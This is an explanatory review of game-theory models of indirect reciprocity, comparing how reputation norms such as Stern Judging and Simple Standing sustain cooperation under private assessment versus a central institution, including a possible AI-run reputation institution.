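# Public reputation institutions and private assessment among unequal observers

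## Reputation, social norms and the question of who judges

Indirect reciprocity is cooperation in which people help those who have helped others. For example, someone gives up an hour to help a stranger, and a person who sees or hears of it is then more willing to help the giver. Biologists, economists and computer scientists study the mechanism because it can explain why people who are not kin, and who may never meet again, help each other. Direct reciprocity, in which the same two people repeatedly repay each other, requires only that each remember the other. Indirect reciprocity builds on a group's collective memory, as Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021) write in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*. Each person can keep their own record of how others have behaved, or a single body can keep one for everybody, and that body could now be an AI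 system.

### The donation game

The standard model is the donation game. One player, the donor, can either pay a cost c to give another player, the recipient, a larger benefit b, or refuse ("defect"), which leaves both players' payoffs unchanged. Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin (2021), in *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, set b = 5 and c = 1, and several other groups use the same ratio.

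With those numbers, a donor loses one point by helping and nothing by refusing. The recipient cannot respond, so a donor who cares only about points always refuses. When two players each take both roles once, each ends with 4 points if both help and 0 if both refuse. If only one helps, the helper ends with −1 and the other with 5. Refusing therefore earns a player one more point whatever the other does, but two players who both reason this way each end with 0 instead of 4.

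Reputation changes this calculation because helping now affects how others treat the donor later. Suppose helping today raises by p the chance that somebody helps the donor at one later meeting. The donor gives up 1 and gets back 5p on average, so donors gain more than they lose when p exceeds 1/5 (in general, c/b). If a good reputation lasts for several meetings, a smaller p is enough. But p is above zero only if later partners consult reputations before they act and those reputations reflect what people did. If defectors have reputations as good as those of helpers, p is zero and a selfish donor will again refuse to help.

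Most models allow three strategies. Unconditional cooperators always help, and unconditional defectors never do. Discriminators help recipients they regard as good and refuse those they regard as bad. Only discriminators make a good reputation worth having, because the other players ignore it.

### Four social norms

A social norm is the rule that turns a donor's action into a good or bad reputation. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) follows the usual practice in the field of ranking norms by how much information they use. A first-order norm uses only the donor's action. A second-order norm also uses the recipient's reputation, and a third-order norm adds the donor's earlier reputation.

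Most of the attention goes to four norms, one first-order and three second-order. Each cell in the table gives the reputation the donor earns.

| Norm | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Simple Standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
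| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

The first two columns are identical for every norm, so the norms differ only when a donor meets a bad recipient. The last column matters most because discriminators refuse to help bad recipients, which is called justified defection. Stern Judging and Simple Standing judge a discriminator who does this as good. Under Scoring (many papers call it image scoring), a discriminator who refuses to help a known defector loses standing, while an unconditional cooperator who helps the same defector does not. Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, describe how unconditional cooperators displace the discriminators as a result, and unconditional defectors then displace the cooperators.

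Because of that weakness, theorists looked for norms that excuse justified defection. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched every norm up to the third order that sorts people into good and bad, and found eight that keep cooperation stable, which they named the leading eight. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) note in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* that Stern Judging and Simple Standing are the two of these eight that need only second-order information. Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone agrees on everyone's reputation.

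### One refusal, two verdicts

Without that assumption, observers who follow the same norm can judge the same act differently. Ana and Ben, for example, both follow Stern Judging. Ana once saw Rui help someone she thinks well of, so she regards Rui as good. On another day, Ben saw Rui refuse to help someone Ben thinks well of, so he regards Rui as bad. Both now watch Dana refuse to help Rui, and both see the act correctly. Ana marks Dana as bad for refusing a good person, while Ben marks her as good for refusing a bad one.

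Ben then meets Dana and helps her, as a discriminator should. Ana sees him help someone she regards as bad, so she marks him bad too. A disagreement about Rui has led to one about Dana, and Ben has lost his standing with Ana, although all of them followed the norm.

The table shows how much each norm is affected by disagreement about the recipient. Under Stern Judging, observers who disagree about the recipient reach opposite verdicts whether the donor helps or refuses. Under Simple Standing they split only over refusals, and under Shunning only over help. Under Scoring such disagreement never splits them, because the verdict ignores the recipient's reputation. The norms that best protect the discriminator therefore depend on information that observers may not share.

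Ana and Ben came to disagree because they had seen Rui in different encounters. Hilbe and colleagues list three ways two observers with the same norm can end up assigning a donor different reputations: they may already disagree about the people involved, one may have missed the act, or one may have misperceived it.

### Private assessment, public assessment and institutions

Under private assessment, each assessor keeps their own opinion of everyone, as Ana and Ben do, so a group of N people can hold up to N separate opinions of any one person. Under most norms, a few mistakes are then enough to end cooperation.

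Under public assessment, everyone uses the same reputation for a given person. According to Schmid and colleagues, theorists usually imagine that a central authority assigns the donor's new reputation and the population adopts it. Others justify the shared reputation by assuming that gossip spreads fast enough to bring private opinions into line before anybody acts on them.

One way to make assessment public is through an institution, in which one or more designated assessors broadcast a single reputation for each person. Radzvilavicius and colleagues describe it with two numbers, Q for the number of assessors and q for the share of them who must regard a person as good before the institution broadcasts "good". The classic model of public assessment is the case Q = 1. Members apply the same norm as everyone else, but *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation*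 (2024) specifies that they judge a donor by the recipient's broadcast reputation rather than their own view of the recipient. This rule keeps the Ana-and-Ben problem from recurring inside the institution. Radzvilavicius and colleagues compare such institutions to credit bureaus, which publish borrowers' standing, and online marketplaces, which pool buyers' and sellers' ratings.

An institution's broadcast has no effect unless people act on it. Adherence means acting on the reputation the institution assigns to someone instead of one's own assessment, and people can always choose not to adhere.

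Observers can agree on a reputation that is inaccurate. Suppose the institution wrongly lists Rui as bad. Everyone refuses Rui, and under Stern Judging nobody loses standing for refusing, because everyone can see that the refusals follow the list. The others continue to cooperate with each other. Only Rui is harmed by the error, losing 5 points per refused encounter until a later verdict corrects it.

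### Mistakes, and how strategies spread

Models contain two kinds of error. In an execution error, a donor who means to help fails to, for example because a bank transfer bounces. Modellers usually assume that nobody helps by accident. In an assessment error, which has probability u, an assessor records the opposite of what the norm prescribes. Radzvilavicius and colleagues set both rates at 2 per cent, so a donor who intends to help a good recipient gets a good reputation about 96 per cent of the time.

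In Hilbe and colleagues' slightly different version, the observer misreads the action and then applies the norm correctly to the misread action. The result is usually the same, except under Simple Standing when the recipient is bad. Either action then earns a good reputation, so misreading it doesn't change the assessment.

An execution error changes the act itself, so everyone who watches sees the same refusal, whereas an assessment error changes only one assessor's record. If 48 onlookers independently judge the same act, each with an error rate of u = 0.02, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is about 62 per cent, so they are more likely to disagree than to agree. A single public judge with the same error rate is wrong 2 per cent of the time, but everyone shares the mistake.

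Nobody in these models reasons out the best strategy. Players copy whoever is doing well. In the simulations of Radzvilavicius and colleagues, a randomly chosen player i looks at another player j and adopts j's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−w(Πⱼ − Πᵢ))),

where Π is a player's average payoff and w sets how strongly payoffs matter. With w = 1, a player earning 0 who looks at one earning 4 copies them 98 per cent of the time. Between equal earners it is a coin toss. Now and then a player picks a strategy at random, which keeps discarded strategies in circulation. For very large populations the same idea becomes the replicator equation, dfᵢ/dt = fᵢ(Πᵢ − Π̄): the share fᵢ of strategy i grows when its payoff is above the population average Π̄, and shrinks when it is below.

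A single defector among unconditional cooperators earns 5 while the cooperators earn about 4 each, so defection spreads. If the others are instead discriminators who follow Stern Judging, agree with one another and make no errors, they all soon regard the defector as bad. The defector earns 0 while they earn about 4 each, so defection dies out, which is what theorists mean when they call cooperation stable.

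Nearly all of this work also assumes that reputations settle before anyone changes strategy. *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (2024) partly justifies this assumption by proving that reputations in the standard model converge to a unique equilibrium, under both private and public assessment, for the four norms above and a fifth called Staying. The proof does not establish whether people change their strategies much more slowly than their opinions of each other, which is an empirical question.

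### Observation capacity

In most models, an observer judges a person by one action, but real observers vary in how many actions they consider. Observation capacity is the number of another person's actions an observer can see and use before judging, and M is the number used. In the model of Michel-Mata and colleagues, an observer with M above 1 uses the social norm to rate each of the M actions as good or bad, and calls the person good if enough of the actions are good.

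To judge a donor's action, an assessor must both see it and know the recipient's reputation. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) separates failures of observation from missing knowledge of the recipient's reputation. If nobody observes the action, the donor's reputation doesn't change, however well the donor behaved. If the recipient's reputation is unavailable, the donor has to act without it. Nakamura and Masuda (2011) had already pointed out in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* that in a large society observers can lack this knowledge as easily as donors can.

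*Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* mentions constraints on people's memory and natural limits on how many partners they can have. An AI system may be less limited in both respects. Pires (2025), in *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, notes that artificial agents can reach many people, and that a whole population can even use a single agent. Copies of one system can also share records, which people can do only by talking.

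In an invented example, a resident of a town of 1,000 who witnesses 20 acts a day sees any particular neighbour act about once in 50 days. If a thousand copies of an AI system each witness 20 acts a day and write them to one log, the log gains an average of 20 acts a day for every resident. Most of the difference comes from the shared log, because a copy that does not share its records sees no more than the resident does. Pires notes that artificial agents can be decentralised, as with language models that run locally.

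Pires and Santos (2025), in *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, model artificial agents that coordinate perfectly, whether through communication, a common reputation database or a single central system. Because these agents share every judgment, they never disagree, but they also all make the same errors.

### What an AI-run institution would change

An AI-run institution, in which an AI system judges people's reputations, would combine a single broadcast with a very large M. Adherents would agree about each person's reputation because they would all receive the same verdict, and many observations per person would reduce the effect of an occasional failed transfer or misread act. The practical questions are whether this would restore cooperation among people who now judge for themselves, and what it would put at risk.

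More observations wash out only those errors that are independent of each other. If the system misreads a whole class of behaviour, or applies the norm wrongly to some group, the thousandth observation carries the same mistake as the first, and a population that has stopped forming its own opinions has nothing to check it against. There is power in it too, since whoever controls the list controls who receives help. Radzvilavicius and colleagues already worry about bribes to the human members of an institution. In the model of Pires and Santos, people who deal often enough with a discriminating artificial agent give up discriminating themselves and help unconditionally. That is comfortable while the agent works. (Their agent takes part in the game and helps or refuses people directly. It broadcasts nothing, so the result bears on an AI-run institution only by analogy.)

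### Kinds of evidence

Most of this research uses mathematics and simulation. Modellers can show that a conclusion follows from their assumptions, and can change one factor, such as the error rate, while holding the others constant. They cannot establish from a model alone that people follow Stern Judging or copy neighbours with higher payoffs. Radzvilavicius and colleagues call such models "a crude approximation" of real behaviour and want laboratory and field studies before anyone makes practical recommendations.

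Experiments with language models, such as *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), are newer. They can show which norm a model applies when asked to judge, which is worth knowing about any candidate for the role of judge. But a model's verdict on a written scenario is poor evidence of how people would respond to it.

*Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* cites many experiments in which people help those who help others. These experiments show that reputation affects behaviour, though usually in small groups over a short time. A norm that holds between people may not apply to machines, since Pires and Santos cite findings that people judge machines mainly by their actions and other people mainly by their intentions. A few studies combine people and machines directly, including *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions*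 (2025).

Working systems, such as marketplaces and credit bureaus, involve real stakes and very large numbers of people. Online buyers respond to sellers' reputations. But marketplaces also rely on refunds, fraud teams and courts, so it is hard to tell how much of the good behaviour is due to the ratings.

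## Models of private assessment: how disagreement ends cooperation

Ana and Ben reached opposite verdicts on Dana because they already disagreed about Rui. How far such disagreements spread through a population depends on the norm. They spread furthest under Stern Judging, and we can show why with a few lines of algebra.

### The collapse under Stern Judging

Let g be the share of all opinions that are good, so that a randomly chosen person thinks well of another with probability g. Suppose for now that different people's opinions of the same recipient are independent. Under Stern Judging, an observer approves of a discriminator's act exactly when the two agree about the recipient. Both think well of the recipient with probability g², and both think badly with probability (1 − g)², so they agree with probability 1 − 2g + 2g².

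With assessment errors at rate u, the share of good opinions stops changing when

g = u + (1 − 2u)(1 − 2g + 2g²).

A change of variable makes this easier to solve. Let x = 2g − 1, which equals 1 when everybody thinks well of everybody and 0 when opinions split evenly. If x′ is the value after each person has received one new verdict, then

x′ = (1 − 2u)x².

The value of x stays constant only at 0 or 1/(1 − 2u). For any u above 0 and below 1/2, the second solution is greater than 1, which would require more than 100 per cent of opinions to be good, so the only possible solution is x = 0, or g = 1/2. If everyone starts with a good reputation and u = 0.02, the share of good opinions falls quickly, to 98, 94, 88, 77, 64, 54 and then 50 per cent after successive rounds of verdicts.

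Defectors win approval as often as discriminators do. A defector always refuses to help, so an observer approves whenever they think badly of the recipient. At g = 1/2 that happens half the time, and recording errors don't change this rate. With b = 5 and c = 1, a discriminator among discriminators gains 2.5 points on average from receiving help half the time and loses 0.5 from giving it half the time, for a net average of 2. A lone defector gains the same 2.5 and loses nothing. The defector's advantage is c/2 whatever the value of b, so discriminators still score lower when help is more valuable.

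If u is exactly zero, x = 1 is also a solution, and everybody can go on thinking well of everybody, but this solution is unstable. If 1 per cent of opinions are bad for any reason, about 2 per cent are bad after the next round, because either the donor or the observer may hold one of the bad opinions. The figure rises to 4, 7, 14 and 24 per cent over the following four rounds, and by the eighth round it is within half a point of 50.

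Uchida and Sasaki (2013), in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*, derived the value of 1/2 and found that execution errors do not change it. The derivation assumes that opinions are independent, which is a fair approximation only when very few people watch each act, because onlookers who watch the same act tend to agree. Uchida and Sasaki therefore added a second equation, for the probability that two people both think well of a third, and again found 1/2 to be the only admissible solution whenever observation is incomplete or observers make any assessment errors.

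The same result can be derived more simply when everyone watches every act. Under Stern Judging, two observers who disagree about a recipient will also disagree about the donor, and two who agree about the recipient will agree about the donor, unless exactly one of them makes a recording error. This happens with probability w = 2u(1 − u) and turns agreement into disagreement or the reverse. The level of disagreement is stable only when as many pairs start disagreeing as stop, which happens when half of all pairs disagree. If a share p of the population thinks well of someone, two random observers disagree about that person with probability 2p(1 − p), which reaches one half only at p = 1/2. Everyone therefore ends up with an evenly split reputation. This happens more slowly than with independent opinions. At u = 0.02, disagreement takes eight or nine verdicts per person to get halfway to its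 final level.

Uchida and Sasaki simulated 100 players, with 99 per cent of them watching each act and 1 per cent of assessments wrong. Opinions were still close to unanimous after 50 interactions but were in complete disorder after 5,000. They explain that Stern Judging has no mechanism for repairing a disagreement. They overstate this slightly when they say that two observers who disagree about a person will go on disagreeing whatever that person does next, since the two will agree about the person again if they agree about the person's next recipient. But for every disagreement that ends this way, another on average passes to a new donor, and errors keep adding more.

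### All eight norms with private opinions

Hilbe and colleagues ran the same kind of test on all the leading eight. Their populations had 50 players, with b = 5 and c = 1. Each bystander saw a given act with probability 0.9, and anyone who saw it misread it with probability 0.05. In each simulation, one of the eight norms competed with unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection. New strategies appeared so rarely that nearly everyone used the same strategy nearly all the time. The researchers calculated how much of the time each strategy prevailed.

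The leading eight, usually labelled L1 to L8, agree on how to judge a donor who meets a good recipient, and all excuse a good donor who refuses to help a bad one. They differ in three cases, which the table lists beside the results.

| Norm | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient | Time norm prevails | Time defection prevails | Cooperation |
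|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | good | good | bad | 30.0% | 65.8% | under 35% |
| L2 (Consistent Standing) | bad | good | bad | 89.1% | 10.6% | rarely above 65% |
| L3 (Simple Standing) | good | good | good | 0.5% | 99.4% | almost none |
| L4 | good | bad | good | 0.1% | 99.8% | almost none |
| L5 | bad | good | good | 0.5% | 99.5% | almost none |
| L6 (Stern Judging) | bad | bad | good | 0.0% | 100.0% | almost none |
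| L7 (Staying) | good | bad | bad | 24.4% | 70.1% | under 30% |
| L8 (Judging) | bad | bad | bad | 50.0% | 50.0% | almost none |

(The figures for L1 and L7 are upper limits, since nobody cooperates while defection prevails.)

Under the four norms that almost never prevail, L3 to L6, a bad donor who refuses to help a bad recipient becomes good, so defectors can regain a good reputation by refusing each other. In populations made up of equal thirds of discriminators, cooperators and defectors, the discriminators thought well of 31 per cent of defectors under L3 and L4, 42 per cent under L5, and 50 per cent under L6 (Stern Judging), which matches the algebraic result. Once defectors are in the majority, these norms can hardly recover. L8 prevails half the time only because its followers come to regard everyone as bad and never help, so natural selection favours neither them nor defectors.

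Under L1 and L7, unconditional cooperators and then defectors take over, as they do under Scoring, but discriminators can return and restart the cycle. Consistent Standing largely avoids this cycle because a good donor who helps a bad recipient loses standing, which penalises unconditional cooperators, while a bad donor can recover by helping anyone. But even a population in which everyone follows Consistent Standing cooperates less than 70 per cent of the time once the error rate passes 5 per cent.

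Part of the reason is the time it takes to clear up a disagreement. Hilbe and colleagues calculated what happens when one player wrongly judges another to be bad, assuming that everyone sees everything and nobody makes another mistake. Under L1, L2, L3 and L5 the population always returns to full agreement, and under L4 and L7 it very nearly always does. Under Stern Judging and L8 it returns with probability 1 − 1/N, or 98 per cent for 50 players. In the remaining cases, one player and the rest of the population end up regarding each other as bad.

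So a single disagreement under Stern Judging usually dies out if everyone observes every interaction and no further errors occur, but in practice errors continue. Recovery among 50 players takes 175 interactions on average, and at an error rate of 5 per cent, an average of two or three of the 48 onlookers misread each one. About 400 new misreadings therefore occur before the first disagreement would have cleared. Consistent Standing always recovers, but its recovery time also grows faster than the population, and new errors accumulate in the meantime.

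### The disputed case of Simple Standing

These results suggest that nearly every good norm fails under private assessment, but norms do better in other models, especially Simple Standing and Staying. *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators* (Okada, Sasaki and Nakai, 2017) simulated 100 players with b = 3, c = 1 and both error rates at 3 per cent. Under private assessment, each player saw each act with probability 0.01. Under public assessment, one device assessed every act, and all players shared its assessment. Each norm had 100 runs, which started with only discriminators and lasted 100 generations.

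| Norm | Private: runs without a defector majority | Private: cooperation | Public: runs without a defector majority | Public: cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 72% | 95.9% | 75% | 89.6% |
| Simple Standing | 77% | 92.6% | 100% | 94.2% |
| Stern Judging | 9% | 50.6% | 100% | 94.0% |
| Shunning | 35% | no run above half | 100% | 55.5% |
| Staying | 97% | 95.2% | 100% | 94.1% |

For their cooperation figures, Okada and colleagues averaged only the runs in which cooperation ended above 50 per cent, so the private figure for Simple Standing leaves out its failures. The two halves of the table also differ both in how many acts people can learn about and in whether they share a verdict. But the strict norms, Stern Judging and Shunning, failed under private assessment even when every player could see every act.

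Simple Standing lasted through 77 per cent of these runs but prevailed for only 0.5 per cent of the time in the simulations of Hilbe and colleagues. Much of the gap comes from what the two groups measured. Okada and colleagues started with cooperation and checked whether it was still there after 100 generations. Hilbe and colleagues measured where a population spends its time in the very long run, including the time after cooperation has failed. In their model, a lone unconditional cooperator takes over a population of Simple Standing players with a probability of about 10 per cent, five times the probability expected by chance. A lone defector then takes over the cooperators with a probability of 67 per cent, but a lone Simple Standing player takes over a population of defectors with a probability below 0.1 per cent. Cooperation can therefore last a long time, but the periods without it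 last far longer. The longer runs of Okada and colleagues are consistent with this, since cooperation lasted only for a limited time under Scoring, Simple Standing and Staying, and longest under Staying.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, analysed all 16 possible second-order norms mathematically. They asked which of them, once nearly everyone follows it, does better than each of the other 15 when a small minority adopts one of those instead. Only three can pass this test. One is to regard everyone as bad. The second, Shunning, passes only in a narrow range of conditions, and then produces cooperation only about as often as observers make errors. The third, Simple Standing, produces a cooperation rate of roughly 1 − 2u, where u is the error rate, or 96 per cent at an error rate of 2 per cent.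 Stern Judging fails at every error rate and every ratio of benefit to cost.

Simple Standing passes because observers who disagree about a recipient still agree about a donor who helps. Since most acts in a cooperative population are acts of help, most disagreements about recipients don't spread to donors. At an error rate of 10 per cent, Simple Standing is stable when b/c is 3, but a minority that uses Scoring can invade when b/c is 1.1, and a minority that regards everyone as good can invade when b/c is 20. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki attribute their disagreement with the earlier simulations to method. They compared average payoffs in a very large population, where a strategy that earns less cannot spread by luck, while in a population of 50 it sometimes does. Both results can be right, since a small village might well lose a norm that would hold in an otherwise identical city.

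### What generous assessment repairs and what it costs

Simple Standing's leniency towards donors who help bad recipients has a drawback, which Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) worked out in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*. They assumed that everyone sees every act and calculated how each of the eight norms fares against a few unconditional cooperators or defectors.

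The results depended on how observers judge a good donor who helps a bad recipient. Under L1, L3, L4 and L7, observers judge such a donor to be good. Disagreements then do not spread through acts of help, and cooperation comes close to its maximum when assessment errors are rare. These four norms also resist defectors easily. Their weakness is that unconditional cooperators, who help the good and the bad alike, end up with better reputations than discriminators.

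With a small error rate u and no execution errors, about a share u of observers think badly of any discriminator because they made a recording error, and a further share u, on average, because the discriminator refused someone they regard as good. Unconditional cooperators never refuse anyone, so only recording errors harm their reputations. With b = 5, c = 1 and u = 0.02, the discriminators under Simple Standing earn 0.96 × 4 = 3.84 points, a lone unconditional cooperator earns 0.98 × 5 − 1 = 3.90, and a lone defector earns about 0.30. Compared with unconditional cooperators, discriminators lose ub in help received and save 2uc in help not given, so they do better only if b is less than 2c. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki accordingly find that these four norms resist both kinds of intruder only when b/c lies between 1 and 2, well below the ratio of 5 that many modellers use.

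(The study of 16 norms gave Simple Standing much more room because its closest equivalent to an unconditional cooperator is a player who keeps a private list and means to put everyone down as good. That player makes recording errors too, sometimes refuses people as a result, and loses the advantage.)

L2 and L5 judge a good donor bad for helping a bad recipient. This penalises unconditional cooperators, and the two norms are stable over a wider range of b/c. But disagreements now spread through acts of help, and cooperation is only about 80 per cent even when assessment errors are rare. It stays that high because a bad donor who helps anyone becomes good again in everyone's eyes. Stern Judging and L8 lack this rule, and cooperation under them is 50 per cent or less. Defectors always invade Stern Judging, and they invade L8 unless b/c is above roughly 5 to 10. L5's good result here is consistent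 with its 0.5 per cent in the earlier table, because a norm that is hard to dislodge once common can still be almost impossible to establish among defectors.

Okada and colleagues think unconditional cooperators do some good. In their simulations of Simple Standing and Staying, discriminators and unconditional cooperators settle into a stable mixture in which the discriminators keep defectors out and the cooperators help people whom a discriminator would have refused by mistake. Starting from an even mixture of the two, private assessment produced more cooperation than public assessment, provided that b was above 2 and fewer than 1 per cent of players switched strategy at random. This is a real objection to the idea that a shared verdict is always better. But the protection against defectors requires enough discriminators, roughly 15 per cent of the population under Staying and 40 per cent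 under Simple Standing, and nothing in the model keeps their share above that level. Hilbe and colleagues saw similar mixtures under L1 and L7, and defectors eventually invaded by chance. Okada and colleagues also argue that modern societies would gain more from philanthropy than from surveillance, but a simulation of 100 players is thin evidence for such a broad claim.

Generosity can also be random. Schmid and colleagues distinguish generosity in assessment from generosity in action, and the algebra for Stern Judging shows the difference. Suppose first that people sometimes help a recipient they regard as bad. When opinions are evenly split, half of the observers disapprove whether or not the donor helps, so the donor loses c by giving the extra help and g stays at 1/2.

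Suppose instead that an observer who was about to record "bad" records "good" 10 per cent of the time, with independent opinions and u = 0.02 as before. The share of good opinions about discriminators rises from 50 to 56 per cent, while for a lone defector it stays at about 50. At b = 5 and c = 1 the defector still earns more, 2.51 points against 2.22. If observers forgive 30 per cent of the time, discriminators reach 71 per cent and earn 2.83, ahead of the defector's 2.55, but a lone unconditional cooperator earns 2.95. Random forgiveness thus repairs part of the damage and restores a difference between discriminators and defectors, but discriminators don't earn the most at either level. This holds generally when opinions are independent, because a donor's own view of a recipient doesn't predict what observers think of that recipient. Helping someone the donor regards as good therefore earns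 no more credit than helping someone the donor regards as bad, so helping is worthwhile in both cases or in neither.

### How much depends on the assumptions

All of these models sort people into good and bad, which may be their most important assumption. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) let players give each other graded scores and help anyone whose score is above a threshold. They found, both by analysis and by simulation, that such scores correct errors, and that four norms then remain stable when information is private and unreliable. Intuitively, someone well above the threshold can receive one undeserved bad mark without losing anybody's help, so the mark doesn't lead to a refusal that others might judge differently. The collapse of cooperation therefore depends on yes-or-no reputations,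 and perhaps on observers who judge people by a single act (a later section covers observers who consider several).

Lee, Murase and Baek (2021), in *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, made both reputations and the amount of help continuous. In their model, missing some of the acts mainly affects how opinions converge and does not change the overall conclusion. The norms again differ in how fast they recover from one disagreement, and the decisive factor is again how observers judge a good donor who helps a bad recipient. This agreement is reassuring because the model is quite different. But Fujimoto and Ohtsuki object that work of this kind allows only small changes of strategy, so it never tests a cooperative population against outright free-riders.

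In most of this work, anyone may meet anyone. Real people deal mostly with neighbours and colleagues, and it isn't clear whether that makes cooperation easier or harder to sustain. Hilbe and colleagues suspect that networks would make matters worse, because one person may regularly see dealings that are hidden from the person next door. But Fujimoto and Ohtsuki list spatial structure among the additions that have sustained cooperation in other models. Both could be right about different networks. People in a cluster where everyone watches the same few people should agree more than a random crowd does, but two such clusters may agree less with each other.

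Assuming that everyone shares one norm makes private assessment look better than it is. When observers follow different norms, they can disagree without anyone making an error. If Ana follows Stern Judging and Ben follows Simple Standing, they can agree that Rui is bad, watch Dana help him, and still reach opposite verdicts on her. In the study of 16 norms, Simple Standing can resist small minorities that follow any other second-order norm, but none of these papers models two large groups with different norms coexisting for long. According to Hilbe and colleagues, experiments suggest that people normally follow a variety of norms. They also found that Consistent Standing, which performed best in their main simulations, can lose to strategies that differ from it in a single entry.

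Finally, observers in these models make their errors independently. People who misunderstand an act often misunderstand it in the same way, for instance because it looked bad from where they were all standing, and an error that everybody shares creates no disagreement. Under Stern Judging, when everyone watches every act, disagreement approaches one half for any w above zero, so correlation between errors only slows the decline in agreement. If nine errors in ten were common to all observers, the decline would take about ten times as long, or nearly 90 verdicts per person to get halfway. In a group whose members come and go faster than that, the collapse might never happen. Preventing it altogether requires w to be zero, which people who judge alone cannot arrange. The players in these models never discuss their judgments with each other, and Hilbe and colleagues expect that some of the norms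 that fail here could sustain full cooperation if they did.

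## Models of a central institution that broadcasts reputations

A central institution can give donors and onlookers one opinion of each recipient and so end the disagreements that undermine private assessment. How much cooperation this restores depends on how many members the institution has, how many of them must approve of a person, and whether anyone acts on the broadcast.

### From separate judgments to one broadcast

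In the model of Radzvilavicius and colleagues, everybody plays the donation game with everybody else in each round. The institution then updates Dana's reputation as follows.

1. Each of the Q members picks at random one encounter in which Dana was the donor. They pick independently, so they usually watch different acts.
2. Each member looks up the recipient's current broadcast reputation and applies the norm to what Dana did. With probability u, the member records the opposite verdict.
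3. If at least a share q of the members recorded "good", the institution broadcasts that Dana is good. Otherwise it broadcasts that she is bad.
4. In the next round, donors who meet Dana go by that broadcast.

If g is the probability that any one member approves of Dana, the probability G that the institution lists her as good is

G = Σ C(Q, k) gᵏ(1 − g)^(Q−k), summed from k = qQ (rounded up) to Q.

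A strict institution requires every member's approval, so G = g^Q. A tolerant institution requires only one approval, so G = 1 − (1 − g)^Q. Suppose there are three members, and each approves of Dana, who usually helps, with probability 0.96 and of Carl, who rarely helps, with probability 0.10.

| Approvals needed | Dana listed as good | Carl listed as good |
|---|---|---|
| Three of three | 88.5% | 0.1% |
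| Two of three | 99.5% | 2.8% |
| One of three | 99.99% | 27.1% |

In the full model, g also depends on G, because members judge Dana by the broadcast reputations of the people she met, so one has to solve for both together.

### A single judge under Stern Judging

*Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (Peña, Garcia and Handfield, 2026) still uses the classic model with a single judge. The model's formulas under Stern Judging take only a few lines to derive and appear in *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation*, which leaves out execution errors.

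In a population of discriminators, everyone treats recipients exactly as Stern Judging requires. The judge consults the same list as the discriminators, so she approves of them unless she makes a recording error, which happens with probability u. A share 1 − u of discriminators therefore have a good reputation.

A single defector added to the population refuses to help every recipient. With probability 1 − u the recipient is on the good list, and the judge approves of the refusal only by mistake, with probability u. With probability u the recipient is on the bad list, and the judge approves with probability 1 − u. Adding the two cases gives the defector a 2u(1 − u) chance of a good reputation.

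Discriminators earn (b − c)(1 − u) on average and the defector earns 2u(1 − u)b. Dividing both by 1 − u shows that discriminators do better when b − c > 2ub, or

b/c > 1/(1 − 2u) = 1 + 2u/(1 − 2u).

At u = 0.02, 98 per cent of discriminators and 3.9 per cent of defectors have good reputations, and cooperation is stable if b/c exceeds about 1.04. With b = 5 and c = 1, discriminators earn 3.92 points and defectors 0.20, compared with 2 and 2.5 under private assessment. The single judge makes as many mistakes as any private assessor, so the improvement comes entirely from agreement among observers about who has a good reputation.

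Unconditional cooperators can't invade either. They lose standing whenever they help someone listed as bad, so their chance of a good reputation is (1 − u)² + u², or 96.1 per cent, and they earn 3.80.

Peña and colleagues offer a general reason for this stability. They evaluated all 1,048,576 combinations of a strategy and a norm that may use both players' reputations and actions, and found 1,024 that were both highly cooperative and highly stable. Each pairs a discriminating strategy with a "consistent" norm, under which observers approve of exactly those who act as the strategy prescribes, provided the other player follows it too. If there are no execution errors, such a norm gives followers of the strategy good reputations more often than anyone who deviates from it. Only two of the leading eight qualify, Stern Judging and Consistent Standing. In the private simulations of Hilbe and colleagues,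 Consistent Standing did best of the eight and Stern Judging did worst, so consistency does not protect a norm from failing once observers disagree.

### Size and strictness

Radzvilavicius and colleagues simulated 50 players who all followed the broadcast. They set both error rates to 2 per cent, with b = 5 and c = 1. In each generation there was a 2.5 per cent chance that one player switched to a random strategy. Each run lasted 10,000 generations. They measured cooperation over the last 5,000 generations and averaged it over 2,500 runs.

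A single judge produced high cooperation only under Stern Judging and Simple Standing. With more members, all four norms could support high cooperation if the threshold suited the norm. Strict institutions did best under Stern Judging and Simple Standing, and tolerant ones did best under Scoring and Shunning. With a tolerant two-member institution, Shunning, usually the worst of the four norms, produced as much cooperation as Stern Judging.

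Scoring and Shunning need tolerance because a discriminator gets a bad mark for refusing a bad recipient. One wrongly listed person thus costs several discriminators their reputations, and whoever refuses them loses standing in turn. Solving the model's equations for a population of discriminators shows how far this goes. With a single judge, 34 per cent of them have good reputations. If two members must both approve, hardly anyone does (0.04 per cent). If either member's approval is enough, the figure is 99.8 per cent, since one unlucky meeting with a bad recipient does no harm unless the other member also picks a bad moment. (In one of their Scoring equations Radzvilavicius and colleagues print 1 − e₂ where their own table of probabilities has e₂, their symbol for the assessment error. The table is right.)

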